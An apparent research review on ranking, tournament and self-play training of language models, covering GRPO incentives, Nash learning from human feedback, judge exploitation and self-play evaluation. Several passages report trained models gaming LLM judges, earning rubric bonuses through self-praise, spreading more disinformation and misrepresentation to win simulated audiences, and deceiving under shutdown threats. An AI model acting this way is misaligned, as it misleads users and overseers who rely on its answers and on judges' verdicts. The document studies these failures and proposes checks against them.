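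GRPO does much better here because it takes the size of the loss into account, but it can still favour risky reports. In a group of 15 careful reports and one risky one, the standard deviation depends almost entirely on how far the risky report's score is from the others. Its advantage is 3.9 if the figure is right and −3.9 if it is wrong, even though a right figure raises the score by 0.1 and a wrong one lowers it by 0.6. Since the figure is usually right, training favours risky reports while they are rare. In groups of 16, training stops favouring them when they make up about 8% of reports, which lowers the average score by only about 0.014. In groups of two, the better attempt always gets 1 and the other −1, so GRPO only ranks the attempts. Dr. GRPO, a variant that Yang and colleagues also tested, avoids the problem because it does not divide by the standard deviation.

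### Choosing how much risk to take

Lazear and Rosen assumed that workers could not choose how much luck affected their output, and thought this assumption mattered only if workers disliked risk. Hvide (2002), in *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, found that even when workers do not dislike risk, letting them choose it leads to too much risk and too little effort in the tournament.

The earlier example with two workers shows why. If both accept twice as much luck, an extra unit of output raises the chance of winning by half as much, so each produces 0.5 units instead of 1. Each still wins half the time, at a quarter of the effort cost. *On the Choice of Risk and Effort in Tournaments* (2010) tested a similar game in a laboratory. People made less effort when luck mattered more, but they did not learn to choose the higher risk.

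This explanation depends on effort lowering the payoff of whoever makes it, so it applies to language models only if the reward also penalises attempts that are long or use a lot of compute. The unchecked figure is a more direct problem, because the risky report wins more often even if taking the risk saves no effort.

In *Choosing Your Own Luck*, Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2025) reach a more favourable conclusion about contests with risk. They prove that when contestants choose both how much effort to make and what kind of luck to add to it, giving the whole prize to the winner produces the most effort on average, for a wide range of effort costs. When contestants can't choose their risk, sharing the prize can be better.

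However, their contestants can only take fair gambles, which leave average output unchanged. A contestant whose effort is worth 0.6 could turn it into 0.7 six times in seven and 0 otherwise. This beats a sure 0.6 in 86% of contests, and the organiser loses nothing on average. A language model can also take gambles that lower its average score. Ranking by pairs rewards it for replacing a sure 0.6 with a gamble that scores 0.7 more than half the time and 0 otherwise, even if its average score falls almost to 0.35.

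As with the prize for picking the most apples, rewards that favour the top places make worse gambles attractive. In one knockout between eight attempts, the winner earns 3 points, the runner-up 2, two others 1 each and the rest nothing. If seven of the attempts are careful reports, the eighth does better by gambling if it has at least a 30% chance of success. Repeating the knockout with the same reports and adding up the points moves this threshold back towards one half, because the careful reports then finish nearly level with each other.

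Whether such gambles are harmful depends on how people use the model. Kim and colleagues cite the Rainhill Trials of 1829, held to find the best locomotive for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway. The railway needed one excellent design, so it mattered little if other entries broke down. Similarly, someone who asks for three reports and can recognise the best one would get an average of 0.66 from the risky policy and 0.6 from the careful one. Someone who asks for only one report is better off with the careful policy.

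After training with ArenaRL, the model produced a valid answer to 99% of the research tasks, up from 32%, so the experiments do not suggest that ranking made it reckless. But running out of space is a failure that any judge can see. Ranking gives the model more incentive to include an unchecked figure if the judge cannot tell when it is wrong, because the figure then helps the answer win whether or not it is right.

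## When a judge or an audience picks the winner

When opinion decides the winner, a poor output can win because the majority cares little about the choice while the minority cares a great deal, or because the people or models choosing are mistaken. An unchecked figure helps a report win only if the judge believes it.

### Answers that no other answer beats

Developers usually train chatbots on human preferences in two stages. People compare pairs of answers to the same question, and a reward model learns to give each answer a score that predicts their choices. The chatbot then learns to write answers with high scores. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

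Giving each answer a single score assumes that people who prefer X to Y and Y to Z also prefer X to Z. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that real preferences can form cycles. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, show that a population can have such a cycle even if no individual does. Their example has three answers and three equally common types of user. The first type prefers answer 2 to answer 1, the second prefers 1 to 3, and the third prefers 3 to 2. Each type chooses at random in the other two pairings. Answer 2 then beats answer 1, answer 1 beats answer 3, and answer 3 beats answer 2, each with two thirds of the votes.

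Munos and colleagues therefore look for a policy that no other policy beats in more than half of comparisons. If *P*(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers an answer from π to one from π′, they want the policy that achieves

max over π of [min over π′ of *P*(π ≻ π′)]

Each vote goes to one policy or the other, so their vote shares always add up to 1. The target policy is a minimax strategy for this game, which von Neumann's theorem guarantees exists when the number of possible answers is finite. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) calls this policy the von Neumann winner, following a 2015 paper by Miroslav Dudík and colleagues. It is Borel's "method of play better than all others" with answers in place of moves, except that another policy may tie with it.

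In the example, the von Neumann winner gives each answer a third of the time. If the first type instead made up 30% of users and the other two 35% each, it would give answer 1 35% of the time, answer 2 35% and answer 3 30%. A reward model would score answer 1 slightly above the others, so a chatbot trained to maximise the score would always give answer 1, which gets only 35% of the votes against answer 2. If the first type grew to 40% of users, with 30% for each of the others, the chatbot would switch entirely to answer 2, while the von Neumann winner would change only to 30% for answer 1, 30% for answer 2 and 40% for answer 3.

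Self-play can approximate this policy. In *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), each training step draws two answers independently from the current policy and updates the policy according to which answer is preferred. Munos and colleagues draw the second answer from a mixture of the current and initial policies, or from an average of past policies, which is similar to the remedies for circling in other games. A tournament that compares every pair in a group of attempts is also similar to self-play, because it rewards each attempt for beating others by the same policy.

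### A winner with a lower average value

As in any two-player game with a fixed total, spite is impossible here and the minimax guarantee holds in full. But it is a guarantee about votes, and a designer may care more about how much users value the answers. Suppose that there are two answers, A and B, and two groups of users:

| | Value of A | Value of B | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of users | 1 | 0.9 | A |
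| 40% of users | 0 | 1 | B |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.94 | A, by 60 to 40 |

The von Neumann winner always gives A, since A beats any policy that sometimes gives B. Users would be better off on average with B, where each person in the majority loses 0.1 and each person in the minority gains 1. RLHF also picks A here, because with only two answers the one with more votes gets the higher score.

The associated zero-sum game leaves out how well two players do together, and a vote leaves out how much each voter cares. In both cases, a policy can be unbeatable and still do badly on the measure left out. An overproducing plant wins by making its rival worse off, but A doesn't win by making B worse. The 40% lose out because their votes count no more than those of people who barely care either way.

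Real choices reveal a little more than this, because people who barely prefer one answer may sometimes pick the other. The standard Bradley–Terry model assumes that a user who values X at *u*(X) and Y at *u*(Y) chooses X with probability

1/(1 + e^(−β(*u*(X) − *u*(Y))))

The number β measures how consistently people choose the answer they value more. In the example, the minority almost always votes for B once β is 5 or more, while the majority's votes depend strongly on β:

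| β | Majority's votes for A | All votes for A | Winner | Average value of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62% | 38% | B | 0.94 |
| 10 | 73% | 44% | B | 0.94 |
| 20 | 88% | 53% | A | 0.6 |
| 50 | 99% | 60% | A | 0.6 |

A wins only if β is above about 16. Inconsistent voters therefore lead to the better answer here, because their inconsistency shows that they don't care much.

### How much value a vote can lose

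Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how bad this can get. For a given population, they divide the highest average value that any permitted policy could give users by the average value of the policy that the method produces. The method's distortion is the largest this ratio can be in any population. They assume that all values lie between 0 and 1 and that the method can use an unlimited number of votes. In the example with A and B, the ratio is 0.94/0.6, or about 1.57, when A wins.

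Their bounds depend on the quantity

*D* = (β/2)(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

which is 1.08 when β is 1, about 2.5 when β is 5, and close to β/2 for larger values.

| Method | Distortion if the policy can change freely | Distortion if it must stay close to a reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one vote per user | At least *D* | At least *D* |
| Nash learning | *D* | *D* |
| RLHF | At least about β for large β, at most *D*² | Can grow exponentially with β |

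Nash learning is therefore the best possible method by this measure. RLHF can be about twice as bad even without the limit on how far the policy can move. With the limit, it can be far worse, and its distortion can be infinite if the choice of one answer in a pair depends on the other.

Nash learning has this guarantee because the von Neumann winner gets at least half the votes against every permitted policy, including the one that users value most. If that policy were worth more than *D* times as much to users on average as the winner, it would get more than half the votes. The guarantee weakens as β grows, and at β = 10 it ensures only a fifth of the best possible average value.

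No method can do better in general, because answers of very different value can receive the same votes. Suppose β is 10 and about 9% of users value one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0. The remaining users value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.02. Nearly all of the small group vote for the special answer, and 55% of the large group vote against it, so every comparison ends in a tie. The special answer is worth 0.09 on average and the others 0.018, but nobody can tell from the votes which answer is special.

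RLHF does worse because its reward model can fit other comparisons better by getting the one that matters wrong. Suppose that β is 10 and two users in 10,000 value answer *b* at 1 and the other two answers at 0. Everyone else values *c* at 1, *a* at 0.1 and *b* at 0. The reference policy almost never gives *c*, and training must stay close to it, so the choice is between *a* and *b*. On average, users value *a* 500 times as much as *b*, and *a* beats *b* with 73% of the votes. But against *c*, *b* gets 2.5 votes in 10,000 and *a* gets only 2.2. If nearly all the comparisons involve *c*, the reward model scores *b* above *a*, and RLHF chooses *b*. Nash learning compares a policy only with rivals that also stay close to the reference policy, so it chooses *a*.

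These populations are designed as worst cases, so the bounds don't show how much value is lost in practice. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) measured this loss in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, using people's ratings of four coffees and one simulated vote per person for training. Under Nash learning, the ratio for the worst-off group was 1.28, so that group could have had 28% more value from the coffee that suited it best.

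Brodkey and colleagues reduced this to 1.08 by serving different coffees to different groups. In the example with A and B, a chatbot that recognised the two groups could give each its favourite, and everyone would get 1. Their method learns such a policy even when groups overlap and each user votes only once. It needs information about users that predicts what they like, and without that its worst case is again *D*.

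### Messages that win over an audience

So far, users have known what they value, but an audience can also choose a message because it believes something false. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. They used two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with 8 billion parameters. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

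For each source, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of twenty people, including some film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each read both messages, wrote down their thoughts and chose one. One training method taught the model to imitate the message most of the audience chose. The other also taught it to predict the audience's thoughts.

The trained models then competed with their untrained versions. The table gives the trained models' share of the votes.

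| | Sales | Elections | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, winning messages | 50.1% | 52.4% | 55.4% |
| Qwen, winning messages and comments | 50.5% | 53.0% | 57.5% |
| Llama, winning messages | 56.3% | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Llama, winning messages and comments | 55.9% | 54.9% | 52.4% |

El and Zou had GPT-4o check the messages for several kinds of misconduct. The next table gives the share of messages it flagged, with the relative changes for the two methods in the last column.

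| Behaviour | Model | Before | Winning messages | With comments | Relative changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation, sales | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% | +57%, +40% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% | +6%, +14% |
| Populism, elections | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% | +12%, +12% |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% | +6%, +8% |
| Disinformation, elections | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% | +22%, +27% |
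| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% | +26%, +26% |
| Unsafe encouragement, social media | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% | +6%, +16% |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% | +27%, +40% |
| Disinformation, social media | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% | +139%, +189% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% | −15%, −29% |

Misconduct rose in nine of the ten rows. The exception is disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell by up to 29% even though the model won more votes. The largest relative increase, 189%, took Qwen from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49, which was still a lower rate than Llama's. The 57% rise in misrepresentation amounts to about five more sales pitches in 1,024.

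The paper's headline figures can also mislead because they pair a 4.9% gain in votes for Llama with a 22.3% rise in election disinformation for Qwen, a different model.

The labels also need careful interpretation. The disinformation check flags only numbers in a message that are missing from the source. It would catch a post that reports 80 deaths in a bombing when the article says at least 78, but not a false claim without a number. The populism check flags charged phrases such as "take back", which need not be false.

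When El and Zou described their simulated people by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of by biography, the trained models still won more votes. Populism rose by an average of 19% and misrepresentation by 18%. Election disinformation did not change on average and unsafe encouragement fell by 6%, so the audience affects what a model learns to say.

Real people also preferred the trained model's messages in the one case that El and Zou tested. Thirty-eight people compared sales pitches by Llama before and after training, and picked the trained version 520 times out of 925 (56%). This supports using simulated customers to predict sales, but it doesn't show that people chose the pitches because of misleading claims.

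### Whether competition caused the misconduct

The misconduct in this experiment is not spite, because both messages in a pair advertise the same product or support the same candidate, and neither can change what the other says. A pitch that invents a soft silicone case wins because the audience likes silicone. In a real election, a candidate could also win by making voters think less of an opponent, but the models in this experiment had no opponent to attack.

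The experiment doesn't show that ranking caused the misconduct either. Both training methods taught the model to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred, so no version was trained on a reward that didn't compare messages. A seller with no competitors could also invent a silicone case if it earned money for every sale. To separate the effect of ranking from the effect of rewarding sales, El and Zou would have needed simulated customers who saw one pitch at a time and said whether they would buy. They would also have needed a model trained on randomly chosen messages, because training a model on its own writing might change its behaviour whichever messages it imitates. Qwen's sales pitches give some reason to suspect this, since misrepresentation rose while the model won almost no extra votes.

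Describing a task as a contest may not be enough to make models deceive. In *Lying to Win* (2026), models played a game under three sets of instructions. Telling them they could win or lose did not lead them to deceive, but threatening them with shutdown did in some cases. The experiment didn't train the models, so it doesn't show what they would learn if deceiving won them the game.

### Answers that convince a judge

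School mathematics questions each have one correct answer, so persuasion can be measured separately from quality. In Zhou's *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), the small model Qwen3-4B answered such questions and judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. It was then trained to favour the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. On 1,319 new questions, the share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct went from 21% to 20%.

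Zhou had kept the accuracy low by preventing the model from reasoning before it answered. When the model could reason, it got 84% of answers right, and the judge overstated its accuracy by only 9 percentage points. A judge can overstate accuracy only by marking wrong answers as right, so the overstatement cannot exceed the share of wrong answers.

Zhou also ran a control that *Moloch's Bargain* lacks. A second version of the model learned from pairs in the same way, but Zhou used the correct answer instead of the judge to pick the better attempt. The judge's error did not grow, and accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points. Since both versions learned from comparisons, the judge's mistakes, rather than the use of comparisons, caused the inflation.

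A better judge reduces the problem. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used GRPO to train two small models on school mathematics, with a fixed judge's verdicts as the reward. Average accuracy on new questions did not rise by more than 4 percentage points in any of the 12 pairings of model and judge. When correct answers earned the reward instead, the larger model improved by 5.4 points, but the smaller one showed no clear gain. The table shows the smaller model's results with three judges from the same family.

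| Judge's parameters | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, late in training | Model's accuracy, before | Model's accuracy, after 150 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45% | 99% | 33% | 9% |
| 3 billion | 27% | 86% | 33% | 25% |
| 7 billion | 16% | 47% | 33% | 33% |

The largest judge was the hardest to fool, but it still accepted nearly half the wrong answers, and the model showed no measurable improvement from training with it. One wrong answer it accepted, from the larger model, had steps that all looked sensible but gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

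In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested both scores and rankings on more open-ended tasks. In one version, a judge gave each answer a score from 0 to 9. In the other, it compared every pair of answers in a group, and each answer's reward was its share of wins. Models learned to exploit the judges in both versions, so the problem can arise without ranking, and switching to ranking does not prevent it.

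Some judges reasoned before deciding, having learned from the verdicts and reasoning of a stronger judge. Models trained with these judges learned to write text that misled the stronger judge too. Its high marks had at first made the reasoning judges seem to solve the problem. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash without writing better answers. GPT-4.1, which had taken no part in the training, judged those comparisons.

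A second model's approval is therefore weaker evidence of quality than it seems. This includes the gains from tournament training on research reports, which held up under a different judge. Those gains may well be real, but only human reviewers or fact-checking can rule out a weakness that the judge models share.

### Rubrics, panels and independent answers

One response is to give the judge a rubric, a list of specific criteria for a good answer. Liu and colleagues found that rubrics brought a weaker judge's marks closer to those of a stronger judge, but models still learned to exploit the weaker judge.

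A rubric doesn't remove the biases of the model that applies it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by planting a known bias. They trained Qwen3-4B on a rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 for a feature unrelated to quality, such as praise for its own answer. In six of eight settings, the total reward kept rising while the rubric score stalled or fell. In the other two, the model didn't learn to exploit the bonus, probably because it rarely produced the rewarded feature initially. The table gives benchmark scores for the models trained with the self-praise bonus.

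| | Instruction following | Health questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Trained on the rubric alone | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Trained with a bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

These figures show that a bias can make otherwise helpful training harmful. They don't show how much harm a judge's natural biases do, because the size of the damage depends on a bonus that the experimenters chose.

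Another response is to combine different judges. Zhou took judges from three families of models and accepted an answer only if all three did. After a model trained by self-play against a single judge, the panel accepted 55% of its wrong answers, up from 44%. When Zhou used the panel's verdict as the reward, the model learned to satisfy all three judges at once, and the panel accepted 73% of its wrong answers, up from 41%. The judges tended to accept the same wrong answers, which would rarely happen if their errors were independent.

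The most effective fix was to have the judge answer the question itself before assessing the model's answer. A judge told to recompute the answer and reject the model's if uncertain still accepted 72% of wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer first, it accepted only 1.2%. Zhou then used a version of this check as the training reward, with the judge solving each problem without seeing the model's answer. After training, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the model's accuracy stayed about the same.

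This works only if the judge can solve the problem. In a programming test, a small judge became slightly less reliable when it wrote its own solution first, while a larger judge became more reliable. The check also needs answers that can be matched exactly, so it can't be used for travel plans or sales pitches.

A designer can still check a sales pitch against the product description. Before the audience votes in El and Zou's experiment, a designer could discard any pitch that mentions silicone when the description doesn't. El and Zou suggest using checks for misconduct during training, but warn that no set of individual checks will catch every kind. A factual check also wouldn't help the 40% of users who would rather have answer B, because answer A can be entirely true and still be worth nothing to them.

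## Why winning does not show whether agents are improving

Even when the rules decide the winner, so that no judge can be misled, a win shows only that one agent was better than another. Two equal agents each win half their games, whether they are beginners or masters. In self-play the opponent is always about as good as the agent, so the win rate stays near 50% however much the agent improves.

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, a tiny version of poker and a negotiation game. Against its own version from 16 updates earlier, the model won 52.3% of the time at update 16, 51.7% at update 128 and 50.9% at update 384. In the same experiments, the average score of a model with 4 billion parameters on eight benchmarks of mathematics and general knowledge rose from 34.0 to 44.5. The win rates stayed near 50% and did not show this improvement.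 Rewards from a tournament within a group have the same limitation, and Yang and colleagues warn that their reward curve does not show whether training has converged.

Matches against an equal opponent are the least useful for measuring progress, but they are the most useful for training. If an agent wins with probability *p* and receives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the variance of its reward is 4*p*(1 − *p*). This is 1 for an even match, 0.36 if the agent wins 90% of the time and 0.04 if it wins 99%. An agent that nearly always gets the same reward learns little about which of its moves mattered.

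### Programs that evolve against each other

Researchers encountered this problem in the 1990s with competitive coevolution. In a typical experiment, two populations of programs play against each other, and the programs with the best results leave copies with small random changes. Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller described the Red Queen effect in such experiments in 1995. It is named after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. The populations' scores against each other stay flat if both improve at the same rate, but also if both cycle through old strategies or drift at random.

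Cliff and Miller's solution was to play the best program of each generation against the best programs of earlier generations. Simione and Nolfi (2019) distinguish progress against current opponents (local), past opponents (historical) and new opponents (global). Earlier experiments had shown no long-term global progress, and most ended in a cycle in which the agents abandoned and rediscovered similar strategies. Later algorithms produced global progress between simulated predator and prey robots by training each agent against a wider range of opponents.

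### The numbers game

Richard Watson and Jordan Pollack made the problem easier to study in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (2001) by using games so simple that a player's skill is obvious. In the simplest game, each player is a whole number from 0 to 100, and the higher number wins. Richter calls this number the player's objective fitness in *Codynamic Fitness Landscapes of Coevolutionary Minimal Substrates* (2014). The player's subjective fitness is the share of randomly sampled opponents it beats, and selection depends only on this share.

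Suppose one population has numbers from 60 to 70 and the other has numbers from 20 to 30. Every member of the first population wins all its games and every member of the second loses all its games, so a 70 leaves no more copies than a 60, and a 30 no more than a 20. Selection stops working in both populations until their ranges overlap again by chance. Researchers call this loss of signal disengagement.

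*Co-evolutionary Design II*, a set of lecture notes by Noble, describes an experiment by Watson and Pollack with two populations of 25 players. When each player met 15 opponents, both populations climbed to the maximum. When each met only one, the populations repeatedly disengaged. Noble also describes a remedy by John Cartlidge, which rewards a test-setting player for telling good opponents from bad ones instead of for defeating them all.

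Disengagement can also happen between equals if a game is easy to draw. Li and colleagues trained four language models on the same three games as *SPIRAL*, and the share of draws rose from 7–13% at the start of training to 25–31% at the end. When they trained the models on several hundred variants of 29 games, the share of draws never averaged more than about 15%.

In another of Watson and Pollack's games, each player has several numbers, and a good player has high ones throughout. Two players compare only the number on which they are most similar, and the higher one wins. Funes and Pujals, in *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*, give the exact rule for two numbers. The following players obey it:

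| Generation | First number | Second number | Total | Why it beats the previous generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 10 | |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 6 | The first numbers are closer, and 6 is more than 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | The second numbers are closer, and 1 is more than 0 |

Each generation beats the one before, while the total falls from 10 to 1. A match between generations 1 and 3 would reveal the decline, because their second numbers are closer together than their first, and generation 1 wins on those by 5 to 1. In Watson and Pollack's experiments with ten numbers per player, selection could push objective fitness down in the same way, and Noble points out that this decline was not random drift.

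But a game that allows such cycles does not have to produce them. Funes and Pujals studied a single player that changes its two numbers by a small random step and keeps the change only if the new version beats the old one. They proved that this player makes steady progress on average. Their rule implies that half of the winning steps lower the total. If the longest step is 1, these steps lower it by about 0.35 on average, while the other half raise it by about 0.85. The steps in the table are unlucky ones. The proof assumes that the numbers have no upper limit. The player does worse in some other games. It wanders at random in a perfectly balanced game, and in a deceptive one it keeps beating its predecessor but becomes almost certain to lose to its distant ancestors.

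In 1998, Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack described another failure, the mediocre stable state, in which both sides stop improving although much better play is possible. For example, two chess players might know only one quiet opening and always draw with it. Either would lose at first by trying something else, so neither does. The negotiating models that listed the other player's items instead of their own were in a similar position, since neither copy could gain by being the only one to follow the rules.

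### How ratings can rise without progress

Developers often summarise many matches with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If agent A has rating *a* and agent B has rating *b*, the system predicts that A's average score, counting a draw as half a win, will be

1/(1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400))

After each game, the agent that did better than predicted takes points from the other. The predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every agent's rating would not change them. If all the agents improve equally, their ratings stay the same.

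Ratings can also rise without any improvement. A new version that beats its predecessor in 64% of games earns a rating about 100 points higher. Ten such versions add 1,000 points, which implies that the last would beat the original in 99.7% of games. That prediction holds only if strength adds up from one version to the next. In the numbers game, rating each generation against the one before it would put generation 3 at the top and generation 1 at the bottom, although generation 1 beats generation 3.

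The *SPIRAL* win rates show how large an untested prediction such a chain can produce. If the model had won 51.7% of its games against the version from 16 updates earlier throughout training, each 16-update step would be worth about 12 Elo points. Over 384 updates, this would add up to about 280 points, which predicts that the final model would beat the original one 84% of the time, but only a match between the two could confirm this.

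New arrivals can inflate ratings too. Suppose an agent that never changes has the usual starting rating of 1,500 and beats a new agent, also rated 1,500, in ten games out of eleven. Their ratings move apart until the gap is 400 points, at 1,700 and 1,300. If an equally weak agent rated 1,500 then replaces the weak one, the first agent's rating climbs to 1,800. With more such replacements, it approaches 1,900 without the agent improving.

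A rating is more informative alongside a direct measure of play. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), a small language model trained on single moves of a board game reached a rating of 1525, compared with 1287 for the untrained model. The untrained model forfeited 121 of its 160 games, mostly too early to show how well it could play, while the trained model forfeited none. Much of the gap may therefore come from learning to make legal moves. The researchers also compared each move with perfect play. In completed games, the trained model chose an optimal move 77% of the time.

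### Digital Red Queen

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether beating peers leads to general skill. It used Core War, a 1984 game in which short programs called warriors share a simulated computer's memory. Each warrior tries to be the last one running by making the others crash, for example by overwriting their instructions. The game treats code and data alike, so warriors can also copy or rewrite themselves.

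The language model GPT-4.1 mini wrote the warriors and proposed changes to them, and the program kept those that did best. The language model did not learn. In each round, a new warrior evolved to defeat the champions of earlier rounds. At every moment of a battle, the surviving warriors shared a fixed number of points. Destroying a rival therefore never reduced the total, so the cause of Schaffer's paradox was absent.

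For comparison, Kumar and colleagues evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 warriors written by people. For 96.3% of the human warriors, at least one of these specialists won or tied. But a single specialist beat or tied with only 27.9% of them on average. A warrior that GPT-4.1 mini wrote without evolution beat 1.7%.

They then ran 96 separate lineages for several rounds and tested the champions against 317 human warriors. On average, later champions beat or tied with more of the human warriors, even when each round used only the previous champion as an opponent. One of the strongest champions beat 80.1% of the human warriors and tied with another 4.4%. So in this game, competition between peers did produce skill against outside opponents.

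The champions also behaved more alike as the rounds went on. Kumar and colleagues described each warrior's behaviour by its scores against the human warriors, and these profiles came to vary less from lineage to lineage. The code stayed as varied as before, so the lineages were finding different ways to write programs that performed similarly. The convergence in behaviour was weak and visible only across many lineages. Improvement may explain some of it, since warriors that beat every human warrior would all have the same profile.

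This sameness is less serious than a mediocre stable state, because the warriors improved as they converged. Within each round, the method also protected variety by having each warrior compete only with others that used similar amounts of memory and ran similar numbers of parallel processes. When Kumar and colleagues removed this protection, the search found weaker warriors.

### From games to mathematics

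Core War tests programs on the game they evolved to play, but researchers who train language models on games usually want them to get better at something else. Liu and colleagues used average scores on the eight benchmarks to compare self-play with imitating 25,000 games played by a larger model.

| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
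| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play helped every model, but the last two, which had already been trained to follow instructions or to reason, gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. Training on poker alone brought the first model to 43.4, so the variety of games contributed little to its score.

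Li and colleagues started self-play only after the models had learned to imitate a larger model's games, and they found smaller gains. The table shows how self-play then changed the models' average score on 13 benchmarks.

| Model | *SPIRAL*'s games and method | Many games, *SPIRAL*'s method | Many games, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | +1.9 | +0.2 | +2.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | +0.4 | +1.7 | +2.8 |
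| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | +0.2 | −0.6 | +0.9 |
| GLM-4-9B | +1.1 | −0.2 | +0.3 |

During training, both methods subtract an expected result from each game's actual result, but they estimate the expected result differently. *SPIRAL*'s method keeps a separate average for each variant and side, so with hundreds of variants, most averages rest on only a few games. The new method also draws on results from similar variants. The scores come from selected points in each training run, so the smallest gains may be due to chance.

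An inexperienced model may therefore be able to learn much of what it gains from self-play by imitation instead, provided the examples include reasoning. When Li and colleagues deleted the reasoning from their example games and kept only the moves, Qwen3-4B-Base learned to answer immediately, and its average fell from 45.5 to 28.8.

Self-play can have the same effect. When Liu and colleagues trained a model without *SPIRAL*'s separate averages for the two sides, its written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, until it only announced its move. Its score on general reasoning fell from 44% to 40%. A match between two current copies could not have revealed this decline, because both had stopped reasoning.

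*Stratagem* (2026) also reports that rewarding only the final result teaches game-specific tricks. Its method gives more weight to games in which the model's reasoning is general and adapts to the situation, and it improved scores in mathematics, general reasoning and programming. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) adds information from a search that ranks alternative moves. Qwen3-4B-Base's win rate at games it had not trained on rose from 15% to 45%, and its average on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.1 to 36.6. A larger model that reasoned at length before answering was already close to the maximum in mathematics, so the paper concludes that transfer depends on the model.

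### Models that set their own problems

In another form of self-play, one copy of a model invents problems and another solves them. The two copies have different goals, and the problem-setter can succeed without teaching the solver anything. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) gives the example of ever longer multiplications. However much the solver improves, the problem-setter can adjust the length to keep the solver's success rate at the level that maximizes the problem-setter's reward.

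Progress in such systems often stops early. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports that an earlier method, R-Zero, usually levels off or gets worse after three rounds, with performance falling back towards that of the original model. The problems look varied but increasingly rely on the same underlying patterns. By requiring more variety in those patterns, the R-Diverse method kept improving models for five rounds. The answers can also become less varied. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that a model's outputs became less random during training, though more slowly if the problem-setter stopped learning.

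Other methods have a built-in limit. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) studies self-play in which a model learns to make its answers resemble a set of good examples. The model's average score on four benchmarks stopped rising after the third of six rounds. Imitation would be expected to level off this way, because the model has less to learn from the examples as it comes to match them.

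### Measuring against something outside

An agent's win rate can rise when its opponent is fixed. Liu and colleagues also trained a model against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and its win rate rose from 0% to 37.5% and then 62.5%. They interpret this as the model learning to exploit a predictable opponent. The rise alone does not prove that, since real improvement would look the same. Better evidence is that the model's benchmark scores levelled off, while those of the self-play model kept rising. Fixed opponents therefore seem more useful for testing than for training, particularly if the agent has never trained against them. Even then, a test cannot show further improvement once the agent always wins. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) attributes many failures of coevolution to the lack of a stable reference that also keeps getting harder.

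Agents can train against a growing archive of their past versions. In Core War, Kumar and colleagues found that training against up to ten earlier champions instead of one reduced the number of cycles in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A by 77%. But Funes and Pujals proved that in a perfectly balanced game, a player still wanders at random even if each new version must beat a series of predecessors. An archive also contains only what the agents have already tried. For example, playing against its past versions could not expose the weakness in KataGo that an outside adversary later exploited.

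Tests on new tasks can come closer to measuring what the designer wants. Li and colleagues set aside 54 game variants and had their two models, both based on Qwen3-4B-Base, play them against a fixed opponent, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, in best-of-three series. The table compares the results with the same models' benchmark scores.

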